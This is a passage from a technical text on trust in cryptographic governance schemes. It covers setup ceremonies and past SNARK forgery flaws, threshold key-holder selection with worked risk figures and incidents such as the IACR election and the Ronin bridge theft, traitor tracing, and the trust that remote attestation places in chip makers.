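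Ethereum's 2023 ceremony had many more contributions and required much less computation. It produced parameters for KZG commitments, which Ethereum uses to handle large amounts of data cheaply, and each contributor dealt with only about 7 megabytes. According to the Ethereum Foundation (2024), it ran for 208 days and collected 141,416 contributions. The foundation warns that this is not a count of people. Contributors had to sign in with a GitHub account or with an Ethereum address that had sent a minimum number of transactions, at one point 128, but many contributions still came from people using several linked addresses. Duplicates don't harm the parameters, but because of them nobody knows how many people would have had to collude, only that it was fewer than 141,416.

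The most reassuring entries may be 14 special contributions, made mostly during two weeks in April that the organisers set aside for them. One team used a satellite, another used a chemical explosion, and another recorded a dog's dinner. The foundation has two sensible reasons for these contributions. A dishonest organiser would struggle to fake a well-documented contribution by people with reputations to lose, and unusual hardware and software protect the result if the standard website has a flaw.

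### Who chose the software, ran the coordinator and checked the transcript

One honest participant is enough to secure a trusted setup ceremony only if that participant's software is also trustworthy. The Ethereum Foundation's *Announcing the KZG Ceremony* (2023) says that the ceremony breaks if every participant colludes or if every implementation has a bug. Most participants will not write their own program, so a reviewer should ask who wrote the one they used and whether they had a real choice of software.

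Ordinary programming mistakes could compromise a ceremony. Bottinelli points out that programs usually leave a secret number in memory after they finish using it, and that compilers sometimes remove the instruction to erase it because the program never uses that memory again. A faulty random number generator could make every contribution guessable, even if all the contributors were honest.

Ethereum did more than most projects to reduce the need to trust its organisers' ceremony software. The foundation commissioned two audits, published a specification that a few people implemented in an afternoon, and listed seven command-line programs by outside developers in addition to the web pages. These programs were only partly independent, because four of the seven used the same library, blst, for elliptic-curve arithmetic. Wang and colleagues found that many other projects documented their ceremonies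 too poorly for anyone to write a second program, so everyone had to run the organisers' code.

The coordinator passes the string from one contributor to the next. The coordinator holds no secret and anyone can repeat its calculations, so it can't forge someone else's contribution. It can still turn people away, lose or withhold the transcript, or fill the list with invented contributors. The best defence is to take part. A contributor who destroyed their number, and who finds their contribution in a valid final transcript, doesn't have to trust the coordinator or any other participant. Everyone else has to trust that at least one contributor in the transcript destroyed their number.

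Ng and colleagues describe replacing the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain. The blockchain then accepts contributions from anyone who pays the fee, and keeps the record. In the first such design, a contribution to a string of only about a thousand powers cost around $315 in fees. *Lite-PoT* allows about 33,000 powers, still far too few for large circuits, by skipping the most expensive check, which is whether the string is well formed. If someone later submits a short proof that it isn't, the contract goes back to the previous string. This replaces trust in one coordinator with trust in the blockchain and in at least one person to check the strings.

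*Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) quotes the protocol's designers as saying that checking a single update could take 55 minutes for a circuit of about two million multiplications. At that rate, checking a transcript of 87 contributions would take about 80 hours. The designers expected the coordinator to do this, along with anyone else who wished to. Baghery argues that this is too lax and describes attacks that are possible unless either all end users or all participants check the final parameters. He also offers a much faster method, in which the verifier combines many items with random weights and tests the total instead of testing each item separately. Errors would cancel out in the total only with extremely low probability.

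Nobody can check a ceremony without its transcript. Wang and colleagues looked for every powers-of-tau ceremony to date and found more than 40. Many projects had not kept the intermediate strings, and some had not even kept the final parameters. All of the ceremonies relied on a central coordinator.

For the solvent scheme, this suggests that the regulator should contribute in both phases. A corrupt ceremony threatens the correctness of proofs, which is the regulator's concern, and a regulator that has destroyed its own number doesn't have to trust anyone else to have done the same. The company is concerned with privacy, which doesn't depend on any participant being honest. Fuchsbauer showed that the most efficient SNARKs stay zero-knowledge even when someone has chosen the parameters maliciously, or can be made to with little loss of efficiency, and Kohlweiss and colleagues confirm this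 for any Groth16 parameters that pass the checks. So the company should check the parameters before using them. Members of the public who want to rely on the proofs without trusting the regulator need their own contributor, perhaps a university or an environmental group.

### The flaw in Zcash's published parameters

Zcash's 2016 setup ceremony was insecure even if all six participants behaved perfectly. It followed the academic paper that Zcash's proof system came from. That paper's setup procedure produced some elements that the system never used, and the ceremony published them. Gabizon (2019), in *On the security of the BCTV Pinocchio zk-SNARK variant*, showed that anyone could use these elements to turn a valid proof of one statement into a valid-looking proof of any other.

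In that system, the prover builds one part of a proof from its private data. A second part is the first with its exponent multiplied by a secret α, and the verifier checks that the two match. A prover doesn't know α, so it can make a matching pair only from elements that the ceremony published both with and without α. The ceremony should have published both forms only for the private data, because the verifier adds the public part itself, but it also published both for the public inputs.

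To illustrate the forgery with arithmetic modulo 11, suppose the public input has weight 3 and the private part of a valid proof is 5.

1. With a public input of 1, the verifier's total is 3 × 1 + 5 = 8, which passes.
2. A cheat wants the proof to cover a public input of 4. The public part becomes 12 = 1, so the private part has to become 7 to keep the total at 8.
3. The cheat adds 3 × (1 − 4) = −9 to the 5 and gets −4, which is 7.
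4. The copy has to change to match. If α is 2, it has to go from 10 to 14 = 3. The superfluous element supplies 2 × 3, and adding 6 × (1 − 4) = −18 to the 10 gives −8, which is 3.

The cheating party never learns α or τ. If the solvent company had used this system, it could have taken its proof for a month it reported honestly and adapted it to any other ledger.

Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, found the flaw on 1 March 2018. According to *The infinite inflation glitch*, he was preparing a talk about the ceremony. By then, the paper and the transcript that an attacker would have needed had been public for years. In *A Note on the Unsoundness of vnTinyRAM's SNARK*, Parno (2015) had already found a different error in a protocol that several related papers built on.

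Four members of the team knew about the flaw. They quietly took the transcript offline and included the repair in the already planned Sapling upgrade, which replaced the old parameters on 28 October 2018. CyberScoop quotes their statement that they kept the secret "even from our own engineers". They told the public in February 2019, after the main systems had been repaired, but Fortune (2019) reported that some smaller projects with the same flaw had received no warning and still appeared vulnerable.

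Keeping the flaw secret was probably the right choice, since announcing it in March would have shown thieves how to exploit it. But for almost eight months, Zcash's users unknowingly depended on four people who could have counterfeited coins and who would not have appeared in an inventory of trusted parties. There is no evidence that anyone exploited the flaw, but forged coins would have looked like real ones, and the system's privacy made them hard to count.

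Withdrawing the transcript also removed the evidence that the parameters came from the six participants. Wang and colleagues note that Zcash later restored the transcript, which let people confirm that nobody had substituted other parameters. A scheme's designers should leave copies of the transcript with several independent archives, even though that makes a dangerous transcript harder to withdraw.

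### Foom and Veil: the missing second phase

Two attacks in 2026 were much simpler. Their targets were Foom, a lottery, and Veil, an anonymous payment service, which both used Groth16 and set it up with a popular program called snarkjs. zkSecurity's *The First ZK Exploits Happened, and They Weren't What We Expected* traces both attacks to the lack of any contributions to the second phase of the setup.

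The program begins that phase by setting two parameters, γ and δ, to the same public placeholder value, the group's generator. The first contribution multiplies δ by a secret number and leaves γ unchanged. If nobody contributes, the program will still export a working verification key in which γ and δ are equal.

A Groth16 proof consists of three group elements, A, B and C. If a, b and c are their exponents, the verifier's pairing equation amounts to

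a·b = α·β + v·γ + c·δ,

where v comes from the public inputs. A forger can copy A and B from the published elements for α and β, which makes a·b equal to α·β without the forger knowing either number. What remains is v·γ + c·δ = 0. In a proper setup the solution is c = −v·γ/δ, and nobody can compute the matching element C without knowing δ. When γ = δ, the solution is c = −v. The forger computes the element for v just as the verifier does, inverts it, and has a proof. With v = 4 in the toy group, c is 7, and 4 + 7 = 0 modulo 11. The proof works for any public inputs, and no private data goes into it at all.

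Veil's users each deposited 0.1 ether, Ethereum's currency, and could later withdraw it from another address by proving that they had made a deposit. An attacker forged 29 such proofs in one transaction and took all 2.9 ether in the pool. At Foom, about $1.4 million was at risk, but two groups of well-meaning hackers emptied the contracts before thieves could. One group used ten forged withdrawals to take 99.97 per cent of the tokens on one blockchain, and the other used thirty to take 99.99 per cent on another.

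Anyone could have spotted the mistake by comparing two entries in a public file. After the attacks, a scan of many blockchains found a few other contracts with the same fault, none holding much money. zkSecurity noted that an audited project could have made this mistake too, because audits often cover the circuit but not the scripts that deploy it. The firm now insists on reviewing those scripts as well.

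Comparing γ with δ detects only a setup in which nobody contributed to the second phase. If a developer had made the only contribution, the two values would have differed and every automatic test would have passed, but the developer would have known δ and could have forged proofs. To rule that out, a reviewer needs the transcript of the second phase and some reason to believe that at least one participant was honest.

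### Whether to hold a ceremony at all

Designers can choose among three kinds of setup.

| Setup | Example | Ceremony needed | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-circuit | Groth16 | A reusable first phase, then another phase for every new circuit | 128 bytes |
| Universal and updatable | PLONK | One for all circuits up to a size limit; anyone may add a contribution later | About 500 bytes |
| Transparent | Systems based on Bulletproofs or FRI | None | Grows with the computation |

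People accept Groth16's ceremonies because it has the smallest proofs and the fastest checking. Its drawback for governance is that some rule changes require repeating part of the ceremony. If the legal limit on solvent sales drops from 500 kilograms to 400, a well-designed circuit can take the new limit as a public input and needs no new parameters. But if the law starts to count sales to subsidiaries as sales to the parent company, the circuit changes and the second phase has to start again.

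Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru (2019), in *PLONK*, presented a system that needs no new secrets when the law changes. Some public values must be recomputed, but anyone can repeat that computation. The ceremony can also stay open, so a foreign regulator that joins years later can add its own contribution and need not trust the original participants for proofs made from then on. Earlier work had argued only informally that PLONK protects privacy. Sefranek, in *How (Not) to Simulate PLONK*, found a privacy weakness in the original specification, and the designers corrected it.

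The proof size and checking time of a transparent system depend on the method. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, a proof of the value of a polynomial with a million terms contains one group element with KZG and about 40 with Bulletproofs, and the time to check a Bulletproofs proof grows in proportion to the number of terms. FRI proofs, which rely on hash functions, are much quicker to check than Bulletproofs proofs but are larger.

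These differences matter a lot on a blockchain, where every computer in the network stores and checks each proof and users pay for it. They matter much less to a regulator that receives one proof a month from each of a few hundred companies. A transparent system is the better default there, because it removes a group of trusted parties in exchange for some disk space and computing time. A ceremony makes sense if proofs must be checked on a blockchain or on very weak devices, or if a transparent system takes the company too long to run. A universal setup is then usually better than a per-circuit one, because it has no second phase that someone could forget to run.

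A proof system that needs no ceremony can still accept false proofs. Zcash's current payment system, Orchard, uses Halo 2, which needs no trusted setup. Wilcox, McGee and Hornby (2026) disclosed in *The Orchard Counterfeiting Vulnerability* that Orchard's circuit had allowed unlimited counterfeiting since May 2022. The circuit did not constrain one of the inputs to a multiplication, so a cheater could enter false values and still pass the check. Hornby found the error on 29 May 2026 with the help of Claude Opus 4.8, an AI model released the day before, and developers fixed it within days. Once again, the system's privacy makes it impossible to prove cryptographically that nobody used the flaw. Whichever setup a designer chooses, somebody has to write the circuit correctly. Now that AI can find such errors in a day, it would be reckless to deploy a circuit without first using AI to look for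 them.

A large enough quantum computer could calculate τ from the published powers of any past ceremony, no matter how many participants had destroyed their numbers.

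## Choosing the people who hold shares of a key

The holders of a shared decryption key have to keep their shares, sometimes for decades, unlike participants in a setup ceremony, who protect everyone by destroying their secret numbers. If too many holders lose their shares, nobody can read the data again, and if too many collude, they can read all of it. Whoever sets up the scheme has to decide how many holders to appoint, how many must cooperate to use the key, and who they should be.

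### Splitting, using and renewing a key

In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir found a way to split a secret using the fact that two points determine a line. Suppose the key to the solvent company's ledger is 4, and any two of the court, the regulator and the auditor should be able to recover it. Working modulo 11, a dealer picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line f(x) = 4 + 3x. The court gets f(1) = 7, the regulator gets f(2) = 10 and the auditor gets f(3) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11. The dealer gives nobody f(0), which is the key.

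The court and the regulator see the line rise by 3 in one step, from 7 to 10, so they go back one step from 7 and find the key, 2 × 7 − 10 = 4. The court and the auditor see it change by 2 − 7 = −5 in two steps, which is 6 modulo 11, or 3 per step, so they also get 4. The court alone learns nothing about the key, because each of the eleven possible keys has exactly one line through the court's point. For a higher threshold t, the dealer uses a random polynomial of degree t − 1, which takes at least t points to determine.

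This leaves two weak spots. The dealer knows the key, and so does whoever puts the shares back together.

Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each holder draws a line, sends every other holder one point on it, and adds the points they receive to their own. If the court draws 1 + 2x, the regulator 5 + 4x and the auditor 9 + 8x, the lines add up to 15 + 14x, which is 4 + 3x modulo 11. The court's total is 3 + 9 + 17 = 29, which is 7 modulo 11. This is the same share as before, but no one has ever known that the key is 4.

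In the exchange, each holder publishes a value made from their secret, and the product of these values becomes the public key. Without careful checks, a dishonest holder who publishes last could divide out the others' values and leave a public key whose secret only that holder knows. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of how elections use shared keys, shows that one of the few published election protocols for arbitrary thresholds had this flaw. In its example, the key needs all three holders, but two are corrupt and one of them learns the whole key even though the honest holder's checks all pass. The usual remedy is for each holder to prove that they know the secret behind their value, as contributors to a setup ceremony do. The voting system Belenios cited the flawed protocol as its basis, but its developers had added a proof of their own, and *REACTIVE* proves that this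 version is secure.

Threshold decryption removes the second weak spot by letting the holders use the key without assembling it. Take multiplication modulo 23 with 2 as the generator, so that the public key is 2⁴ = 16. To encrypt the number 9, the company picks a random exponent, say 3, and stores 2³ = 8 together with 9 × 16³ = 18. Anyone who knows the key can compute 8⁴ = 2, which equals 16³, and divide 18 by it to get 9. The court and the regulator can do this without knowing the key:

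1. The court raises 8 to the power of its share and gets 8⁷ = 12.
2. The regulator does the same and gets 8¹⁰ = 3.
3. Anyone can combine the results with the earlier formula, 2 × 7 − 10, which now applies to exponents: 12² ÷ 3 = 48, which is 2.

The 2 unlocks this message and no other. A holder who agreed to open one month's ledger hasn't agreed to open the rest.

Refreshing shares protects against a thief who steals them one at a time. Each holder hands out points on a random line that passes through 0 at x = 0, and everyone adds the points they receive to their share. If the new lines add up to 5x, the shares 7, 10 and 2 become 1, 9 and 6. These lie on 4 + 8x, so the key is still 4. A thief who copied the court's old 7 and later steals the regulator's new 9 computes 2 × 7 − 9 = 5 instead of 4. But someone with the old 7 and the old 10 can still compute 4, so refreshing helps only if holders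 delete their old shares. The group can also remove a holder by refreshing without that person. This leaves t unchanged, but the group can then survive one fewer further loss.

### Loss against collusion

Suppose three people each hold one share of a key. Over the life of the key, each has a 2 per cent chance of losing their share and a 5 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others. If all three shares are needed, the chance of losing the key is the chance that at least one share is lost, 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9 per cent. Collusion requires all three holders to be corrupt, and the chance of that is 0.05³ = 0.0125 per cent. If any two shares are enough, the chance of losing the key falls to 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12 per cent, but the chance of collusion rises to 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73 per cent.

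In general, if each of n holders is corrupt with probability q, the chance that at least t of them are is

P = Σ C(n, k) · qᵏ · (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from t to n,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k holders out of n. The chance of losing the key follows from the same formula with the probability of loss in place of q and the sum starting at n − t + 1. The last column of the table assumes that two of the holders have the same employer and are either both corrupt or both honest.

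| Holders needed | Key lost | Collusion | Collusion if two share an employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 2% | 5% | – |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% | 5% |
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% | 0.25% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 0.73% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.38% | 0.003% | 0.036% |

With three independent holders, requiring two instead of all three lowers the risk of loss by 5.8 percentage points and raises the risk of collusion by 0.7 points. Requiring all three therefore makes sense only if collusion would do at least eight times as much harm as loss. That could be true of an election, since the organisers can repeat a vote but can't make exposed ballots secret again. Requiring all three is harder to defend for a ledger that investigators might need after an explosion.

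Adding holders usually helps more than fine-tuning the threshold. Requiring four of five holders carries less risk than requiring three of three, both of holders colluding and of too few shares being available. Three of five likewise improves on two of three in both respects. However, it can be difficult to find two more people who are as careful and independent as the first three.

The figures for loss are also too low, because a corrupt holder can refuse to take part. If every corrupt holder refused, the chance that the key is unusable would be 19 per cent when all three holders are required and 1.4 per cent when only two are.

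### The cryptographers' election

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), which runs the main academic conferences on cryptography, had to void its 2025 election because a trustee lost his key, according to *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025). Members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November using Helios, an open-source system that keeps votes encrypted until trustees decrypt the result. Decryption required all three of the association's trustees. Two uploaded their part, but the third, Moti Yung, had irretrievably lost his key.

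Yung is an expert who co-wrote, with Libert, *Non-Interactive CCA-Secure Threshold Cryptosystems with Adaptive Security*, a paper on threshold decryption. Holders' expertise alone shouldn't much lower an estimate of how often they lose their shares.

Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association scheduled a new vote for 21 November to 20 December, with a replacement trustee, clearer written procedures and a threshold of two out of three trustees. According to Turner, the association had originally required all three so that no two trustees could collude, and the new threshold removes that protection. A threshold of three out of five would have kept it while allowing for two lost keys.

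The software may partly explain the original rule. In *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, the speakers explain that Helios did not yet support thresholds below the full number of trustees. Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple workaround. Three trustees sit around a table, and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then hold all three keys between them, while one alone holds only two. The code for generating keys stays short enough for an expert to read during the meeting, whereas software for general thresholds is much longer.

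Copies of the keys need as much thought as the originals. Benaloh and colleagues point out that if a volunteer loses a key, people are likely to blame the organiser and the software supplier more than the volunteer. Both therefore have a strong incentive to keep copies of every key, even if they have no wish to read anyone's vote. Anyone who gets a complete set of copies can decrypt the votes without the volunteers, which is what splitting the key was meant to prevent.

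### Holders who are not independent

As the table shows, two holders sharing an employer can make a 2-of-3 scheme no safer from collusion than a single holder. A weaker link also matters. A 1 per cent chance that the employer orders both to cooperate, on top of their individual risks, would more than double the 0.73 per cent risk of collusion.

A common device supplier is dangerous even if every holder is honest. If all three holders use the same make of device and there is a 1 per cent chance that it leaks keys, the risk of exposure in a 3-of-3 scheme rises about eightyfold, from 0.0125 per cent to about 1 per cent. Shared devices can also make holders lose their shares at the same time. If one faulty update would wipe two of the three shares, a 2-of-3 scheme loses its key as often as a single careless holder would. Holders in the same country may also have to obey the same government, whatever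 their employers want.

A quick test is to find the size, g, of the largest group of holders that one employer, government or supplier could control. If g is at least t, that party can use the key. If g is greater than n − t, it can block everyone else. A 2-of-3 scheme with a linked pair fails on both counts. A 3-of-5 scheme with one linked pair passes. If the pair also loses its shares together, this scheme has exactly the same risks of loss and collusion as a 2-of-3 scheme with independent holders.

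The theft from the Ronin bridge shows how far the nominal and real numbers can differ. Ronin is a blockchain that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity, and the bridge held currency that users had moved there from Ethereum. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) explains that withdrawals needed signatures from five of nine validators, each with its own key. Sky Mavis chose five because some validators' computers kept falling behind, and a higher threshold could have stalled the bridge. On 23 March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar.

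The attacker needed to break into only one company, Sky Mavis, which ran four of the nine validators. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) describes how the attacker got into the company's systems through a targeted phishing message to an employee. A separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran a fifth validator, and in November 2021 it had allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf to cope with a surge in users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. With nine independent validators and a 5 per cent risk each, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about one in 30,000. Here the smallest coalition that could break the scheme was one organisation, and it would have been only two if the permission had been withdrawn.

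Sky Mavis had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and noticed the theft six days later, after a user couldn't withdraw 5,000 ether. It raised the threshold to eight and set out to recruit more validators, eventually over a hundred. Both the number of validators and who controlled them mattered, although Ronin called the small number the root cause. The original nine would have been much safer if nine different organisations had run them. Adding ten more on Sky Mavis's own servers would have helped little.

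Elections have similar problems. Benaloh and colleagues describe a 2022 election in Franklin County, Idaho, in which ordinary citizens acted as trustees, using devices and software supplied by the authorities. Only a trustee's fingerprint could activate a device, but the election administrator controlled the safe that held both the devices and thumb drives with copies of the keys. In Switzerland's internet voting system, Swiss Post holds four keys on machines with four different operating systems. This protects against a flaw in any one of those systems, but the teams who run them all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons that organise the elections hold further keys, which may be independent of Swiss Post unless it also supplies the cantons' computers and software.

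### Clipper's two escrow agents

The US government's Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, was meant to encrypt telephone calls while letting police decrypt them during a lawful wiretap. Each chip had its own 80-bit key, and two escrow agents each kept one of the two pieces needed to reconstruct it. Denning and Smid describe how the key was split in *Key Escrowing Today*. A computer generated a random string as long as the key and compared the two bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. One agent got the random string and the other got the result of the comparison. The key can be recovered from both strings together, but either one alone reveals nothing about it.

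The precautions against loss and theft were thorough. Each agent kept four copies of its half in safes with two combinations, so that no officer could open a safe alone. Officers carried disks in numbered, tamper-evident packages and logged every access. Smid managed the programme and Denning had reviewed it for the government, so neither was neutral. They state that they did not assess how well the safeguards would work.

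The safeguards did much less to prevent capture. The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements* (1994) names the agents as NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, and a division of the Treasury. Both answered to the president. The Attorney General chose them and set the rules for releasing keys, and the Justice Department was to check their compliance. The first user was to be the FBI, also part of the Justice Department. Once an agency certified that it had a lawful wiretap and a government attorney confirmed it, the agents had to hand over the key without weighing the merits of the request.

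NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) records 298 comments from companies and individuals, nearly all opposed. Some argued that the government could not be an independent escrow agent. NIST replied that this was a policy issue, separate from the technical standard, and that the standard's benefits did not depend on who the agents were. That is true of the cipher's strength, but the privacy of the calls depended entirely on the agents. By June, NIST (1994) had told the Senate that a working group was considering organisations outside the Cabinet departments as alternative agents. The programme was defunct by 1996.

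Clipper's agents also lost control of a key once they released it. A machine at the police monitoring site combined the two halves and could then decrypt any call that used the chip, until someone erased the key. In the prototype, an officer had to erase it by hand, and nobody could give the chip a new key afterwards. With threshold decryption, the agents could have approved one call at a time without releasing a key.

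### Why secret decryption leaves no trace

Ronin could match the forged withdrawals to five validators because signatures are public and each validator had its own key. Threshold signatures can be designed to preserve this evidence. In *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability*, Boneh and Komlo distinguish schemes that reveal who signed from schemes that hide it, and propose a scheme that reveals the signers only to someone with a secret tracing key.

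Decryption doesn't create a public record. If the court and the regulator want to read the ledger secretly, they can copy the encrypted file and decrypt the copy with their shares on a private computer. The original file doesn't change, and the auditor's device receives no request. Secret decryption could also happen during an official session. Benaloh and colleagues think it unlikely that anyone would notice if an election authority asked its trustees for a few extra decryptions.

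Colluding holders could also sell access without much risk. Boneh, Partap and Rotem, in *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, point out that in common schemes any t holders can work out everyone else's shares. In the example modulo 11, the court and the regulator know the line, so they know the auditor's share is 2. They could sell that share and frame the auditor, or build a decoder, which is a program that decrypts anything the buyer feeds it but contains no recognisable share.

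Traceable threshold schemes make it possible to identify at least one of the people who built such a decoder. Bhattacharyya, Bormet and colleagues, in *CCA-Secure Traceable Threshold (ID-based) Encryption and Application*, outline the original method:

1. Each holder gets a long code made up of the letters L and R. For every position in the code, the holder has either a left key or a right key, but never both.
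2. Whoever encrypts a message picks a position at random and produces a left part and a right part. Any t holders can decrypt it, whichever mixture of left and right keys they have for that position.
3. An investigator who gets hold of a decoder feeds it messages in which one part is garbage. If the people who built it had only left keys for that position, the decoder can't tell that the right part is bad, and it decrypts the message as usual.
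4. The investigator repeats this for many positions and pieces together a code. The codes are designed so that no mixture made by the colluders can point to an innocent holder, except with very small probability.

The investigator must first obtain a decoder, perhaps by buying one or getting one from a whistleblower. Colluders can avoid handing one over by selling decryption as an anonymous service, which they can shut down as soon as a suspicious message arrives. Boneh and colleagues think many buyers would dislike this arrangement because the sellers would see the secrets first. The researchers' main concern is blockchains that encrypt pending transactions, where validators could profit by decrypting early and trading ahead of everyone else.

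Whoever holds the tracing key can become another trusted party. Canard, Papon and Phan (2025), in *Public Traceability in Threshold Decryption*, note that only a central authority could trace in earlier schemes, and they propose letting anyone trace. Bormet, Faust and Othman (2026), in *Threshold Traitor Tracing Revisited*, show that existing methods fail if the buyer is also one of the key holders, and suggest identifying several colluders instead of one. However, Boneh, Partap and Zhandry (2026), in *Catching Many Traitors in Threshold Traitor Tracing*, prove that with all existing techniques, catching nearly all of t colluders requires the size of encrypted messages to grow at least in proportion to t.

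Tracing can deter holders from selling access, but it is much less useful against the most serious abuse of a governance scheme. Holders who want to read one company's ledger, or whose minister wants to, have no reason to build a decoder for anyone else. No tracing algorithm can catch them if they decrypt the file together and keep quiet, so the choice of holders still matters more than the choice of scheme.

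### A selection procedure

The following steps use the solvent ledger as an example and assume five holders, any three of whom can open it.

1. List whom each candidate answers to. Write down who employs, pays and appoints them, and which governments can give them orders, then count candidates with an entry in common as one. No country should have three of the five holders. A government may refuse to let foreigners block a domestic investigation. If so, the scheme's public description should admit that the government can open the ledgers by itself. Holders with opposing interests are better than holders who are merely respectable. A trade association that would suffer from a leak and an environmental group that wants accidents investigated are unlikely to collude with each other.

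2. Give the holders different devices, with software from different sources. Benaloh and colleagues know of no election in which trustees who represent the public bring their own equipment and understand how to use it. Holders without technical training should each have an adviser whom the scheme's operator neither chooses nor pays. At one election at the Belgian university UCLouvain, outside experts supervised while trustees made their keys on laptops without hard drives or network connections, using code short enough to review on the spot.

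3. Rehearse recovery. The holders should decrypt a dummy file before anyone relies on the key, and again every few months. If one of them has lost a share, the others can issue a new one as long as at least three shares survive. Without rehearsals, the first loss might come to light only after the third. Backups should be in the custody of the individual holders, never together in the operator's safe.

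4. Appoint holders for fixed terms that end at different times, so that no minister can replace three at once. When someone leaves, the others should refresh their shares and cancel all of that person's permissions the same day, which is what Sky Mavis and Axie DAO failed to do. Three former holders who kept shares from the same period could still reconstruct the key, so new ledgers should get a new key every few years.

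5. Publish a log of use. Each entry should state which file the holders opened, on what legal authority and who took part, with a delay if publicity would harm an investigation. Every holder should keep their own record and compare it with the published one. They should also check each file before they decrypt it, because otherwise an operator can slip extra files into a legitimate request.

People who hold shares of a key can leave decryptions out of the log they keep. Benaloh and colleagues suggest giving the shares to secure enclaves instead, which would sign a record of every decryption and later confirm that they had erased their shares. The public could then check how the key had been used without relying on the holders' word, if enough of the enclaves were as secure as their makers promised.

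## What a chip maker vouches for, and what it can change

An enclave that holds a share of a key, or checks the solvent company's ledger, is useful only if people elsewhere can tell it apart from an ordinary program. They can't inspect the processor, so they rely on remote attestation, and therefore on the company that made the chip. That company has to do several things honestly before an attestation can be trusted, and it keeps some control over the chip long after selling it.

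### One attestation on an Intel server

Suppose the solvent company runs the approved checking program on its own server, in an enclave built with SGX, Intel's system for protecting individual programs. During manufacture, Intel burns two secrets into each processor. It keeps a copy of one, the provisioning secret. Enclaves use the other to encrypt the data they store. Intel says it does not know this second secret, and outsiders have to trust that claim. Servers with several processors also create a joint secret during initial setup and send it, encrypted, to Intel.

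An Intel program on the server, the Provisioning Certification Enclave, combines the provisioning secret with the processor's patch level to derive a signing key. Because Intel has the same secret, it can work out the matching public key and issue a certificate for it. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) describes how this certificate traces back to a root key that Intel controls, which lets a stranger confirm that a report comes from a genuine machine. The certificate also contains a number unique to the machine.

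When the company starts the checking program, the processor hashes each piece as it loads and combines the results into one fingerprint, called the measurement. Changing, omitting or reordering any piece gives a different measurement. Anything the program reads later, including the ledger, does not affect the measurement.

The regulator now sends a random number. The program creates a new pair of keys, hashes the public one together with the regulator's number, and asks the processor for a report. The processor puts the measurement, the patch level and this hash into the report, and adds a code that only an enclave on the same machine can check. Another Intel program, the Quoting Enclave, checks the code and signs the report with its own attestation key, which the Provisioning Certification Enclave has already certified. The company sends the signed report to the regulator, whose software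 then does four things:

1. It checks every signature from the report up to Intel's root certificate, and makes sure that Intel has not revoked any certificate along the way.
2. It compares the measurement with that of the approved program, which the regulator can compute by building the program from its source code.
3. It hashes the number it sent with the public key it received and looks for the result in the report. A match means that the report is new and that the key belongs to this enclave, so the regulator can send the enclave messages that the company can't read.
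4. It looks up the machine's patch level in a signed list from Intel.

Real processors report sixteen version numbers for the last of these checks, but three are enough to show how it works. Suppose the machine reports (7, 4, 11), and Intel lists (8, 4, 11) as up to date, (7, 4, 10) as out of date and (5, 3, 9) as revoked. The software goes down the list and stops at the first entry that the machine's numbers equal or exceed in every position. The machine falls short of the top entry because 7 is less than 8, but it meets the next one, so it is out of date. The company can't report newer versions than the machine has, because a processor without the new patches can't derive the signing key that goes with them. The regulator can still accept the machine, perhaps for a month while the company installs the update.

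Intel's newer system, TDX, protects a whole virtual machine and measures its operating system too. But Chuang, Seto and colleagues point out in *TEE.fail* that SGX and TDX both depend on the Provisioning Certification Enclave. Anyone with its signing key can certify a quoting enclave that does not exist and sign any report. Attackers have had to extract such keys from working machines to do this, whereas Intel could use its own records.

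### How AMD's and Nvidia's chains differ

AMD's server processors contain a small separate processor whose firmware both measures the virtual machine and signs the report, so AMD needs no quoting enclave. The signing key normally comes from a secret in the chip combined with the patch level. AMD also offers cloud companies an alternative key. According to Sakurai, AMD derives this key from a seed it keeps for each company, so it could produce valid reports for a company's machines without using a chip. AMD has less influence than Intel over patch levels, because it announces which versions fix a flaw and lets the verifier set a minimum.

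Nvidia gives each of its recent data-centre GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, a unique key and a certificate for that key. The GPU signs a report on its firmware and security settings, and the verifier compares this with reference values that Nvidia publishes. The report does not cover the customer's program, which starts on an ordinary processor inside a confidential virtual machine. The virtual machine checks the GPU's report, sets up an encrypted connection to the GPU and sends it work. The verifier learns about the GPU through the virtual machine, so must check the virtual machine first.

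Chuang and colleagues forged a processor's TDX attestation report, attached a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer, and passed the check while running the work without any protection. A scheme that uses Nvidia's GPUs in this way therefore has to trust both Nvidia and the processor's maker, Intel or AMD, because either of the two companies could break the guarantee alone.

### What the maker can do after the sale

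The table lists five powers that come with running an attestation chain, and applies them to the solvent scheme.

| Power | What it could do to the scheme | Would anyone notice? |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a false device | Let the company pass every check while running a program of its own | Probably not |
| Revoke a real device | Stop an honest company from proving that it complies | At once |
| Decide which patch levels are acceptable | Fail a machine overnight, or keep passing one with a known flaw | A failure, yes; a lenient rating only if outsiders know of the flaw |
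| Ship signed firmware | Change how the processor protects every enclave on it | The version number changes, but Intel encrypts its processor updates, so outsiders generally can't read them |
| End the attestation service | Force every company to replace software or hardware | Yes, usually in advance |

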